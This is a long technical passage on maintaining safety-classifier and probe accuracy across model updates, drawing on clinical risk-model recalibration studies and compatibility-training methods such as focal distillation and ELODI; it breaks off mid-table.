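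This extra certainty lowers recall. The expected false-positive rate falls to about 0.5%, and in the example with normal distributions, recall at that rate is 66% instead of 75%. With more reference items, the deployer could use a less cautious threshold and keep the same guarantee.

### What a new threshold can't restore

Re-setting the threshold controls the false-positive rate but not recall. In Shire and Kim's largest failure, the update had raised recall from 0.396 to 0.791 because the probe was flagging so much. After the re-set, recall was 0.351, lower than before the update. On their second dataset, recall was 0.713 before the same update and 0.626 once the re-set had returned the false-positive rate to its target. In the other seven tests of the group, recall ended close to its old level or above it.

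*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares two kinds of damage using artificial scores. When every score shifted by the same amount, AUROC did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Setting a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. It recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal separating the two classes became weaker relative to the noise.

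Even a weaker signal may not lower AUROC by much. Suppose an update lowers the mean score of harmful items in the earlier example from 3 to 2.5 and leaves harmless items' scores unchanged. The old threshold still gives a false-positive rate of 1%, so the deployer has no reason to change it. AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.961, but recall falls from 75% to 57%. Only the labelled harmful items in step 5 would show the loss clearly.

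To find out which kind of damage occurred, Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones on the same items. If the points lie close to a rising line, the update has mostly shifted or stretched the scale, and a new threshold should be enough. If the points are widely scattered, the new version orders the items differently, and the deployer should look at the flips.

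The reference items also have to match current traffic. If a deployer collected them before it opened its service to hospitals, they will contain few of the medical questions that the new version might block. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 study that Shire and Kim discuss, found that re-setting a threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless items came from the population for which the deployer had set the original threshold.

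Using recent, unlabeled live traffic would keep the reference current, but it works only if the share of harmful items stays the same, because the method chooses a new threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before. Shire and Kim simulated a rise from 1% harmful prompts to 5% at the time of the update. The method raised the threshold as if the score scale had changed, and recall fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. A deployer should therefore have people check that the reference items are harmless and should protect the set from tampering.

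Finally, a threshold can't separate items with the same score. In one dataset Berlin used, 24 harmless items shared the highest score, so the lowest possible false-positive rate above zero was 0.04%. The problem is worse for classifiers that return only a few levels of severity.

### Mapping new embeddings back to old ones

When an update has damaged a probe's ranking, retraining the probe usually repairs it. Duan found that retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the backbone's embeddings still contained the information the probes needed. Retraining requires labels, but Duan also tested a repair that doesn't.

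The repair, called realignment, runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new backbones and fits a map that converts the new embeddings into approximations of the old ones. The old probe is then applied to the converted embeddings. Of 216 tests, 111 needed a repair, and realignment succeeded in all 111. For harmful prompts, it raised AUROC to about 0.955, compared with 0.951 before the update. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, so success didn't require a full recovery or a working threshold.

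Shire and Kim checked the old threshold after realignment with two kinds of map. They ran nine tests of each map on each of their two groups of updates, and nine more on their own fine-tuned models. With a general linear map, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. AUROC had barely changed in these tests before realignment, so there was little loss of ranking to repair.

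A deployer that uses realignment should re-set the threshold afterwards. The deployer also needs access to both backbones' embeddings, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. A provider could make realignment unnecessary by training the new backbone so that old probes still work on its embeddings.

### A score scale that survives each release

If a provider has many customers, each would have to re-set its own thresholds after every update. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, proposes that the provider do the work once for all of them, by adding a conversion step after the model so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate.

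For each release, the provider scores a large set of harmless items with the new model and calculates the share that reaches each raw score. It then converts the raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Scores between these points follow the logarithm of the rate, so a raw score that 0.3% of harmless items reach becomes about 0.40. A customer that blocks at 0.5 would wrongly block about one harmless item in 1,000 before and after the update, without changing its code.

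The converted score is not a probability of harm. Logistic recalibration aims for probabilities, but it needs labelled examples of both harmful and harmless items. Berlin uses only harmless items because they are plentiful and change slowly, while new attacks are rare and hard to label. Converting the whole scale also helps customers with several thresholds.

Berlin tested the method on credit-card transactions, using one set of legitimate transactions to fit the scale and another to check it. At targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the actual false-positive rates were 1.02%, 0.10% and 0.009%. The last figure is based on only 13 wrongly flagged transactions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test covered a single fraud detector, so it shows that the conversion can be accurate, but not that it stays accurate through real updates or works for safety classifiers.

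A fixed scale also doesn't keep recall from falling. If a new version caught half as much harm, its scores would still be scaled so that 0.5 meant one false positive in 1,000 harmless items. Berlin therefore recommends comparing versions by their recall at the same false-positive rate. The scale is based on the provider's harmless items, not each customer's. On a crime-fiction site, far more than one in 1,000 harmless passages might score above 0.5, and that share might change with each release, so the site would still need to rescore its own reference set.

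## Choosing between recalibration, revision and refitting

A new threshold corrects one point on the score scale. A deployer that uses several thresholds, or reads scores as probabilities, may need to correct the whole scale. If the new version ranks items less accurately than the old one, the provider has to change the model itself. Biostatisticians have long faced this choice with clinical risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as death within a year. These scores become inaccurate as patients and treatments change, and researchers have compared small corrections with large ones on real patients. None of the clinical studies below tested a safety classifier, and moderation differs from medicine in ways that affect the choice.

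### From a new intercept to new predictors

Many clinical risk scores come from logistic regression. The model multiplies each predictor x, such as age or a blood test, by a coefficient β. It then adds the results to a constant α, called the intercept:

Z₀ = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

The logistic function converts this total, Z₀, into a risk, 1/(1 + e^(−Z₀)). Z₀ is the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of risk/(1 − risk). A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2.

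Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, describe three updates, from the smallest change to the largest:

- New intercept: Z₁ = a + Z₀
- Logistic recalibration: Z₂ = a + bZ₀
- Revision: Z₃ = a + β₁′x₁ + … + βₚ′xₚ

A new intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope. A slope below 1 makes predictions less extreme, which is often necessary when the original model overfit a small dataset. Revision re-estimates individual coefficients, and refitting re-estimates all of them.

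The largest update, extension, also adds new predictors. For example, *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) added the level of the hormone progesterone to a model for early pregnancy. With one new predictor m and its coefficient γ, the formula is Z₄ = a + β₁′x₁ + … + βₚ′xₚ + γm.

| Update | Numbers to estimate | Data needed for each patient |
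|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 1 | Old prediction, outcome |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 | Old prediction, outcome |
| Refitting | p + 1 | All predictors, outcome |
| Extension by one predictor | p + 2 | All predictors, the new predictor, outcome |

The last column matters to anyone who deploys a hosted safety classifier. These deployers have the scores and can label some items, so they can recalibrate. They can't revise the model because they don't have its weights or the embeddings the weights are applied to.

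Updating only the intercept, or recalibrating with a positive slope, keeps patients in the same order of risk, so AUROC does not change. Revision and extension can change the order, which can raise or lower AUROC.

### Two updates of an IVF model

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* (Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon, 2023) updated a published model that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby across up to six cycles of IVF. The model's developers used data on about 114,000 women who started treatment in the UK between 1999 and 2008. Ratna and colleagues tested it on 91,035 women who started between 2010 and 2016.

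The average prediction was almost right, so a new intercept made little difference. But the calibration slope was 0.74, so the model's low predicted probabilities were too low and its high ones too high. Logistic recalibration therefore shrank every coefficient by about a quarter. Revision changed the coefficients by different amounts, as these examples show.

| Predictor | Original | Recalibrated | Revised |
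|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI instead of standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male factor infertility | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |
| No previous pregnancy | −0.077 | −0.057 | −0.143 |
| Unexplained infertility | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.057 |

In ICSI, an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg. For two couples who differ only in treatment, the original and recalibrated models give the ICSI couple the better chance, while the revised model gives the IVF couple a very slightly better chance. Revision also reversed the signs of the coefficients for male factor infertility and for three terms that together describe the year of treatment.

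Ratna and colleagues chose the revised model because its predictions agreed with the observed birth rates in all ten groups of women, grouped by predicted chance of birth, while the recalibrated model's agreed in nine. Revision didn't improve the ranking, as AUROC went from 0.68 to 0.67. Some of the changes in the coefficients may also be artefacts of missing data. The newer records lacked pregnancy history for every woman and the duration of infertility for 97%, so the researchers estimated both from older data.

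The same study updated a companion model that makes its prediction after the first embryo transfer. Its slope was 0.68, even further from 1, yet logistic recalibration gave the best agreement and the researchers made no further changes. A poor slope alone therefore doesn't show that a model needs revision.

### The closed testing procedure

Ratna and colleagues judged the updates by comparing plots. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a formal procedure that selects the smallest adequate update:

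1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the original plus a new intercept. If it doesn't fit significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the recalibrated one. If it doesn't fit significantly better, use the recalibrated model. If it does, use the refitted model.

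Each step is a likelihood ratio test. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the outcomes that actually occurred, and the test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood of the refitted model − log-likelihood of the simpler model)

If the simpler model is adequate, this value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of extra values that refitting estimates, which is p + 1 in the first step, p in the second and p − 1 in the third.

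The order of the tests limits false alarms. Testing each update separately against the original would create three chances for a false alarm. With this order, a model that needs no update changes only if the first test gives a false alarm, which should happen 5% of the time. In Vergouwe and colleagues' simulations, it happened 5% to 8% of the time, most often in the smallest samples.

In one example, Vergouwe and colleagues took a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is slow-growing and applied it to 278 men whose cancers had been found by screening. Of these men, 49% had slow-growing cancers, compared with 20% of the hospital patients used to develop the model. The refitted model fitted far better than the original, with a statistic of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom. But it didn't fit significantly better than the original with a new intercept (7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.40),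 so the procedure stopped at the new intercept.

Refitting would have done harm in this case. The refitted model's calibration slope was 0.86 after correction for testing it on the same men used to fit it, compared with 1.01 for the model with only a new intercept. Refitting also reversed the sign of the coefficient for one tumour grade, from −0.30 to 0.37. That reversal was probably noise, given the sample of 278 men and the lack of significant evidence that the coefficients had changed.

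In larger samples, the procedure can select refitting for very little gain. It selected refitting for a model that predicts death after brain injury, tested on 822 patients, although AUROC rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. For a model that predicts serious infection, tested on 2,019 children with fever, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.77. A significant test result means that the coefficients have probably changed, but the change may be too small to matter.

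### Why the pregnancy and transplant studies disagree

Two later studies used the procedure and reached different conclusions about refitting. Van Calster and colleagues updated a model for pregnancies that doctors can't locate on an ultrasound scan. The model predicts whether the pregnancy has failed, is in the womb or is ectopic (growing outside the womb). They updated it once for later patients at the same London hospital and once for patients at another.

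In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015 to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They tested each updated model on the next quarter's patients.

The table shows Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Lower is better, but scores aren't comparable across columns.

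| Update | Pregnancy, same hospital | Pregnancy, other hospital | Lung transplant, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 0.286 | 0.118 |
| New intercept | 0.165 | 0.278 | 0.113 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.158 | 0.267 | 0.113 |
| Refitting | 0.157 | 0.266 | 0.118 |
| Closed testing | 0.157 | 0.266 | 0.116 |
| Extension | 0.150 | 0.262 | Not tested |

In the pregnancy study, the procedure selected refitting at both hospitals, with p-values below 0.0001. At the first hospital, refitting improved the Brier score by 0.015, but recalibration alone achieved 0.014 of that. Adding progesterone as a predictor improved the score by a further 0.007, so new information helped more than re-estimating the weights of the existing predictors. Anthropic's redesigned classifier, which judges an answer together with the question, is a comparable extension.

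In the transplant study, neither refitting nor the closed testing procedure ever beat recalibration. Quarterly refitting did no better on the Brier score than leaving the model alone, and it was worse at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.570 against 0.603 for the unchanged model. The refitted models had a calibration slope of 0.021, so their predictions had almost no relation to actual risk. The closed testing procedure made 12 updates in 24 quarters, and 5 of them were refits.

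The amount of data probably explains most of the disagreement. The pregnancy model has six coefficients, and the first hospital had 128 ectopic pregnancies, the rarest outcome, or about 21 per coefficient. The transplant model has 14 coefficients, and an average quarter had 60 deaths, or about 4 per coefficient. The transplant model also uses a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, as a predictor. No patient had such a rise in 7 of the 24 quarters, so those quarters provided no data for estimating its coefficient.

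Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that refitting needs at least 10, and preferably 20, cases of the rarest outcome per coefficient. The pregnancy study met it, but the transplant study did not. When Schnellinger and colleagues refitted the model each quarter on two years of data instead of three months, its Brier score improved to 0.113, matching recalibration.

### How many labels an update needs

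Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score*, measured the effect of sample size. They built a score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of US high-school students, such as whether a student had been bullied or felt hopeless. The score estimates whether the student reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then updated the score for four later surveys, using between 250 and 4,000 labelled records and repeating each update 50 times with different samples.

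The score still ranked records well in all four later surveys, with an AUROC between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of them. Refitting on 250 records, which contained only about 19 to 27 attempts, lowered AUROC by around 0.04. A new intercept gave a better Brier score and AUROC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

Ma and colleagues called a score closely calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 records, updating only the intercept met this standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 66% to 84% for logistic recalibration and 22% to 70% for refitting. With 2,000 records, updating only the intercept met it in at least 92% of repetitions. Estimating a slope as well made the results less reliable here because the original slope was already close to 1.

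These numbers apply to one score with 14 questions and an outcome reported by 7% to 10% of students. Formal methods can give different minimums. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) uses the example of a three-predictor model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, where the risk is about 6%. The standard calculation gives a minimum of 453 people, of whom 27 would develop an ulcer. That many people should give stable predictions across the population, but precise estimates for individuals may require more.

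None of these rules transfers directly to neural networks. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from its backbone has 4,096 coefficients, so ten harmful items per coefficient would require about 41,000 harmful items, but Shire and Kim trained working probes on 4,000 prompts in total. The clinical rule assumes ordinary regression with a few chosen predictors, and methods that keep coefficients close to zero or to their old values can work with less data. A provider can check whether its sample is large enough by training on half of it and then on all of it. If the results on separate test items differ a lot between the two runs, it needs more labels.

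### How often to update

An update can make an accurate model worse. In the 2021 survey, the suicide-screening score was already well calibrated, and updating it on small samples mainly added random error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) reports that, in a simulation where the rate of events stayed constant, every updating method left calibration further from its target than not updating did.

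Schnellinger and colleagues found that recalibrating every two years gave worse calibration than recalibrating every quarter, while refitting improved with the longer interval because more data had accumulated. Frequent recalibration therefore suits small amounts of new data, while refitting works better once more has accumulated. Each update also needs testing and, in medicine, sometimes approval, although regulators can agree to a plan of changes in advance.

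A provider can also update a model only when monitoring shows a problem. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did this for ten years with three models that predict complications after surgery, as described in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. Their system triggered an update when calibration worsened. It recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the hospital readmission model six times.

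Changed coefficients alone don't justify a refit. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), a study of Polish intensive care units, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between periods. The model still ranked later patients well and its slope stayed near 1; only its intercept moved, because the coefficient changes partly cancelled out. Anyone planning an update should therefore first measure the whole model's ranking, slope and intercept on new data.

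### Recalibrating moderation scores

Logistic recalibration works for any classifier that returns a numerical score between 0 and 1. A deployer labels a sample of items, converts each raw score s into log-odds, and fits a logistic regression with the label as the outcome and the log-odds as the only predictor. The regression gives a and b, and the recalibrated score is

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(s/(1 − s))))

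Suppose the fit gives an intercept of −1.0 and a slope of 0.8.

| Raw score | Log-odds | −1.0 + 0.8 × log-odds | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.68 | 0.94 |

A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.68. A cut-off of 0.50 on the new scale corresponds to a raw score of 0.78, because the raw log-odds are (0 + 1.0)/0.8, or 1.25. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the deployer has to replace them with values such as 0.0001 and 0.9999. The deployer should leave out zeros that only mean the classifier didn't check that category, as with OpenAI's hate scores for images.

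If a deployer uses a single threshold, recalibrating and then flagging at 0.50 has the same effect as flagging raw scores at 0.78. The deployer could reset the raw threshold using only harmless items, without paying for harmful ones. Recalibration is more useful when one score triggers several actions, or when moderators read 0.68 as a 68% chance of harm.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better recall. In the example, a deployer that keeps its threshold at 0.50 stops flagging everything with a raw score between 0.50 and 0.78, including any harmful items in that range. Davis and colleagues saw a similar loss with their readmission model. Updating the model restored its calibration and accuracy but lowered its recall below where it had started, whereas recall rose over the years without updates.

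Recalibration also can't undo flips caused by a change in ranking. Suppose the old version scored a threat at 0.80 and a nurse's question about a fatal dose at 0.40, with a threshold of 0.50. The new version scores the threat at 0.60 and the question at 0.75. Recalibration changes these scores to 0.34 and 0.47. Both now pass at 0.50, and lowering the threshold to 0.30 to catch the threat would block the question again.

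Other values of a and b wouldn't fix the order, because any positive slope leaves the question above the threat, and a negative one would reverse every other pair as well. The provider has to change the model instead. Researchers have tried training clinical models to preserve the old ranking.

The rule is different for a classifier that has to choose exactly one category for each item, because recalibration can change its ranking. Van Calster and colleagues found this in a model with three possible outcomes, where the adjusted score for each category depends on the scores for the others. Full recalibration also needs more data because it estimates k(k − 1) numbers for k categories, or 156 for 13 categories. Recalibrating a classifier that scores 13 categories separately requires only an intercept and a slope for each, or 26 numbers.

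### One correction for every group

A correction fitted to all traffic together can harm a smaller group. Suppose a new version's scores are too high in English but accurate in Hindi, and most of the labelled items are in English. The deployer fits a new intercept of −0.9. A Hindi threat that correctly scored 0.60 now scores 0.38, and a threshold of 0.50 misses it.

Davis and colleagues looked for effects like this in 1.7 million operations on US veterans, about 91% of whom were men. They recalibrated each model on the whole population and compared the results by sex and race. For the readmission model, the updates returned the gap in accuracy between women and men to about its original size. For the pneumonia model, accuracy had fallen more for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both groups without closing the gap. The updates also improved the pneumonia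 model's calibration more for men than for women, which left a wider calibration gap in later years than the original model had.

A deployer could fit a separate intercept for each language, but each intercept needs enough labelled harmful examples in that language. For languages with little data, the deployer can at least check how the shared correction changes recall and the false-positive rate before applying it.

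### New models, old traffic

Clinical researchers usually apply an existing model to a changed population, so a new intercept often reflects a change in how common the outcome is. A classifier update, however, applies a new model to the same traffic. If the traffic hasn't changed, the need for a new intercept comes from the new model, perhaps because its training data contained a different share of harmful content.

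The choice of update is also different for safety classifiers. Clinical methods try to preserve the old coefficients because they contain evidence from earlier patients, but a new classifier comes with its own weights, which the provider may have learned from far more data than the deployer could label. The deployer can keep the original model, the first option in the closed testing procedure, only until the provider retires it.

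A frozen probe on a new backbone is closer to the clinical case. Its coefficients stay the same while the measurements they apply to change, as might happen if a hospital replaced its laboratory equipment. The clinical methods also apply directly when a deployer keeps the same classifier but launches its service in a new country.

Statistical methods for choosing an update are less helpful for large classifiers. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of guidance and found no updating methods for deep neural networks. The closed testing procedure compares models by counting their coefficients, which makes little sense for a language model with billions of weights. A provider can still follow the procedure's logic by comparing the recalibrated and retrained versions on labelled items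 reserved for that purpose, and choosing the smaller change unless the larger one brings a gain that matters to users.

### Labels, rare harm and attackers

In the transplant study, each patient's outcome was known after a year, and nobody had to judge whether a death counted. A deployer has to pay people to label harm, and their labels depend on the policy they apply. If a provider narrows its definition of harassment, the same posts and scores will produce a different intercept. Medical outcomes aren't always clear either. Ma and colleagues relied on students' own reports, and 16% of those surveyed had no recorded answer to the question about suicide attempts.

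When harm is rare, small labelling errors have large effects. Suppose 1% of items are harmful and annotators label all of these correctly, but also mark 1% of the harmless items as harmful. About 2% of items are then labelled harmful, and a new intercept fitted to these labels would double the average score.

Rare harm also requires much larger samples. Ma and colleagues had around 200 suicide attempts in about 2,000 records. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a deployer would have to label 200,000 random items to find 200 harmful ones. It can label fewer items by sampling high-scoring ones more often, but harmful items are then overrepresented in the sample. To correct this, the deployer records each item's chance of selection and weights the item by the inverse. If it labels every item scoring above 0.50 and one in 100 of the rest, each labelled item from the rest counts 100 times, so a single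 missed threat or wrong label among them can change the result a lot.

Patients don't usually alter their blood tests to get a lower risk score, but people trying to get past a safety classifier look for wording that it scores as harmless. If a new attack scores 0.05, the same as thousands of ordinary questions, recalibration can't separate it from them. The provider has to retrain the classifier on examples of the attack or give it more information. Old labelled examples also become less useful as attackers change their methods, but there may be too few recent ones for a refit. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes the same trade-off for COVID-19, where treatment and patients changed quickly. Its compromise was to update on the latest 2,000 patients.

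### When acting on a score hides the outcome

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients. Doctors treat them because of the warning, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 die. Recalibrating the model on these results will lower the predicted risk to 20%, although 40% was right for patients without treatment. The next doctor may then see no reason to treat. Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on how to update a model when doctors give very effective treatment to the patients it identifies as high-risk.

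Blocking can hide outcomes in moderation too. If a classifier blocks a prompt, the chatbot never answers, so nobody can tell whether the answer would have been dangerous. If an account is banned, the platform never sees what that person would have posted next. But if a deployer stores the blocked text, an annotator can still judge whether it broke the policy, which is evidence that the doctors in the example lack.

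Labels are usually scarcer for items that the old version passed, because moderators mostly read what it flagged. A deployer that recalibrates the new version on moderators' decisions therefore learns little about the items that only the new version would flag. It also needs labels for those items and for a random sample of the items that neither version flagged.

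## Training the new version to stay compatible with the old

If the new version ranks a threat below harmless questions, neither a new threshold nor recalibration can catch it without also flagging those questions. The provider has to prevent such regressions while training the new version. It can train the model to repeat the old version's correct decisions. If other software uses the model's embeddings, the provider can also try to keep the new embeddings comparable with the old ones.

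Most of the methods date from 2020 to 2024, when researchers tested them on photographs, news articles and general language tasks. The results show how each method behaves, but a classifier built in 2026 may gain more or less than they suggest. None of the experiments used a safety classifier, so it is an inference that the methods would work for moderation.

### Extra weight for what the old version got right

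Yan and colleagues, who defined the negative flip rate, also proposed a way to reduce it, which they called positive-congruent training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a classification loss, a number that grows when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Yan and colleagues added a second penalty, which grows when the new model's outputs move away from the old model's:

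loss = classification loss + λ × Σ [α + β × 1(old version right)] × D

The sum runs over the training examples. D is half the squared distance between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Every example has the weight α, examples that the old model got right have the extra weight β, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Researchers call it distillation when one model learns to imitate another's outputs, and Yan and colleagues called their version focal distillation. (Their published formula has a minus sign before the sum. This is evidently a misprint, since it would reward the new model for drifting away.)

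They first trained the same small network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ordinary training, the negative flip rate (NFR) was 6.44%. Focal distillation with α = 1 and β = 5 cut it to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Imitating the old model equally on all examples lowered the NFR only to 3.90%. Providers often build a new classifier by fine-tuning from the old one's weights, but this did not prevent negative flips.

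When the new model imitated the old one only on examples the old one got right (α = 0, β = 1), the NFR was still 5.25%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the new model having to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce the correct part. The setting that worked therefore also pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes. If the old classifier missed a threat in the training data, the label pushes the new score up while the penalty pulls it down. Putting too much extra weight on the examples the old model got right (β = 20) gave an NFR of 6.94%, worse than with no penalty.

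### The price of an avoided regression

The accuracy figures understate what the provider gives up. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the NFR, so readers can also use the published error rates to calculate how many of the old model's mistakes the new one corrected. The table compares ordinary training with focal distillation in four of Yan and colleagues' updates. In the last update, the old model was trained on only half of the training data.

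| Update | NFR | Positive flip rate | Corrections lost per regression avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained | 6.4% to 2.4% | 6.4% to 2.1% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.9% to 2.9% | 9.3% to 6.6% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 4.0% to 2.6% | 11.4% to 9.0% | 1.7 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, with twice the data | 3.6% to 2.4% | 15.1% to 10.2% | 4.3 |

Training the new model to imitate the old one gives up more corrections for each regression it prevents as the quality gap between the models grows. The provider loses almost one correction per regression prevented when the models are equally good, but imitation mostly removes improvements when the new model is much better.

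Applying the second row to the earlier example of 1,000 harmful items gives a rough idea of the effect on a safety classifier. In that example, the new version missed 90 items that the old one caught and caught 90 that the old one missed, so recall stayed at 80%. At a rate of about 1.3 gains given up for each loss avoided, avoiding 50 of the losses would mean giving up about 67 of the gains. The new version would then lose 40 items and gain 23, and recall would fall to about 78%.

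A threat is just as harmful to the person who receives it whether or not last year's classifier would have caught it. The trade lets 17 more harmful items through, so it is a bad one if judged by total missed harm. It may still be acceptable because moderators may rely on the old decisions, and people the old version blocked may still be trying to get through. The provider has to decide whether these reasons justify letting the 17 items through.

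### Keeping the order of the scores

Focal distillation is easiest to judge when a classifier gives one answer per item. When a provider sells scores instead, its customers use many different thresholds, and an update that causes few flips at a threshold of 0.5 may cause many at 0.9.

*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Otles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposed a measure that needs no threshold. It uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. Among the pairs that the old model ranked correctly, it measures the share that the new model also ranks correctly. In the previous section's example, the old version scored a threat above a nurse's question and the new version reversed them, so that pair would count as lost.

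AUROC only loosely limits rank-based compatibility. If both versions have an AUROC of 0.95, the new one ranks 5% of the pairs wrongly. The old version may have ranked all, some or none of those pairs correctly, so compatibility can be anywhere from 0.947 to 1.

Otles and colleagues also trained models with a loss that rewards both ranking well and preserving the pairs the old model ranked correctly. On intensive-care records, this raised compatibility by about 0.02 compared with choosing the most suitable of several ordinary models, with similar AUROC. The gain is small, but the comparison suggests that a provider could easily start by training several candidates and including compatibility among the criteria for choosing one.

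### Why averaged models flip less

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies of a model, reduces the flips that come from retraining alone without pushing the new version to repeat the old one's mistakes.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explained the effect with a simple model. If a provider retrains the same network many times, the logits for one item vary around a mean μ with a spread (covariance) Σ. Averaging m copies leaves the mean alone and divides the covariance by m. The difference between an old ensemble and a new one then approximately follows a normal distribution:

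difference ~ N(μ₁ − μ₂, (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/m)

If both ensembles use the same design and data, the two means are equal, and the difference shrinks toward zero as m grows. If the designs differ, some difference remains no matter how many copies the provider averages.

Suppose a threat scores 1 point above the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across retrained copies. A single copy misses it 16% of the time, and the chance that one copy catches it and the next misses it is about 13%. If each version instead averages the scores of eight copies, the standard deviation falls to 0.35, and the chance that the old version catches the threat and the new one misses it falls to about 0.2%.

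Averaging makes decisions more stable whether they are right or wrong. If the same threat scored 1 point below the threshold on average, a single copy would catch it 16% of the time, while an average of eight copies would almost never catch it. An old classifier trained in the usual way will catch some threats by luck this way, and the provider will probably lose those catches when it first switches to an averaged version.

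Running eight or sixteen models on every item usually takes too much compute, so ELODI uses the ensemble only during training. The provider trains eight copies of the new model from different random starting weights and averages their logits. It then trains one more model to match the averages, using a weighted sum of the classification loss and the squared differences between the logits. Zhao and colleagues compared only the ten classes with the highest logits, which matters for ImageNet but not for a classifier with two classes. After training, the provider discards the eight copies and releases the single model.

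When both versions were trained this way, the NFR for an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 fell from 4.30% to 2.11%. Full ensembles reduced it to 1.95% but took eight times as much computation to run as one model. ELODI also lowered the new model's error rate from 24.66% to 23.10%. By the calculation used in the table, the positive flip rate stayed at about 10%, so the update still corrected about as many of the old model's mistakes. This comparison slightly favors ELODI, because its ResNet-18 was a little weaker than the ordinary one and left more mistakes to correct.

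Zhao and colleagues also tried ELODI on text, fine-tuning two copies of the language model BERT to sort news articles into four topics. The NFR fell from 0.93% to 0.29% with almost no change in accuracy. This is the closest of their tests to moderation, but the task was easier: both models were right about 94% of the time, and the four topics were equally common. The earlier study of retrained toxicity classifiers found that two copies disagreed on 7% to 8% of items, so ELODI may have more randomness to remove in moderation.

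Because ELODI doesn't train a model to match any particular predecessor, it also helps deployers who skip a version. Across a chain of three successive models, the NFR between any two was 2.0% to 2.3%, compared with 3.9% to 4.4% for ordinary training. When the first model had been trained the ordinary way, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for diverging from it, and the NFR of the first update was about 2.5%.

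The main drawback is the compute needed to train eight extra models and run them throughout the final training. That may be prohibitive for a large language model, but it is trivial for probes because they are so small. With linear probes, the provider can skip the final training step. The average of eight linear scores is also a linear score, so averaging the probes' weights gives a single probe with the same output as the ensemble.

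### MUSCLE and large gaps in ability

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapts distillation to language models that a developer has fine-tuned for one task. The developer leaves the base model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. When a new base model comes out, the developer has to train a new adapter, and some answers that were right become wrong.

MUSCLE starts from the new adapter and trains it further, one token at a time. If the model being trained predicts the correct token, the loss pulls it towards the new model's probabilities. If it predicts the wrong token, the loss pulls it towards the old model's. After training, the developer no longer needs the old model.

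The results varied widely. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending of a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | New accuracy with MUSCLE | Change in NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
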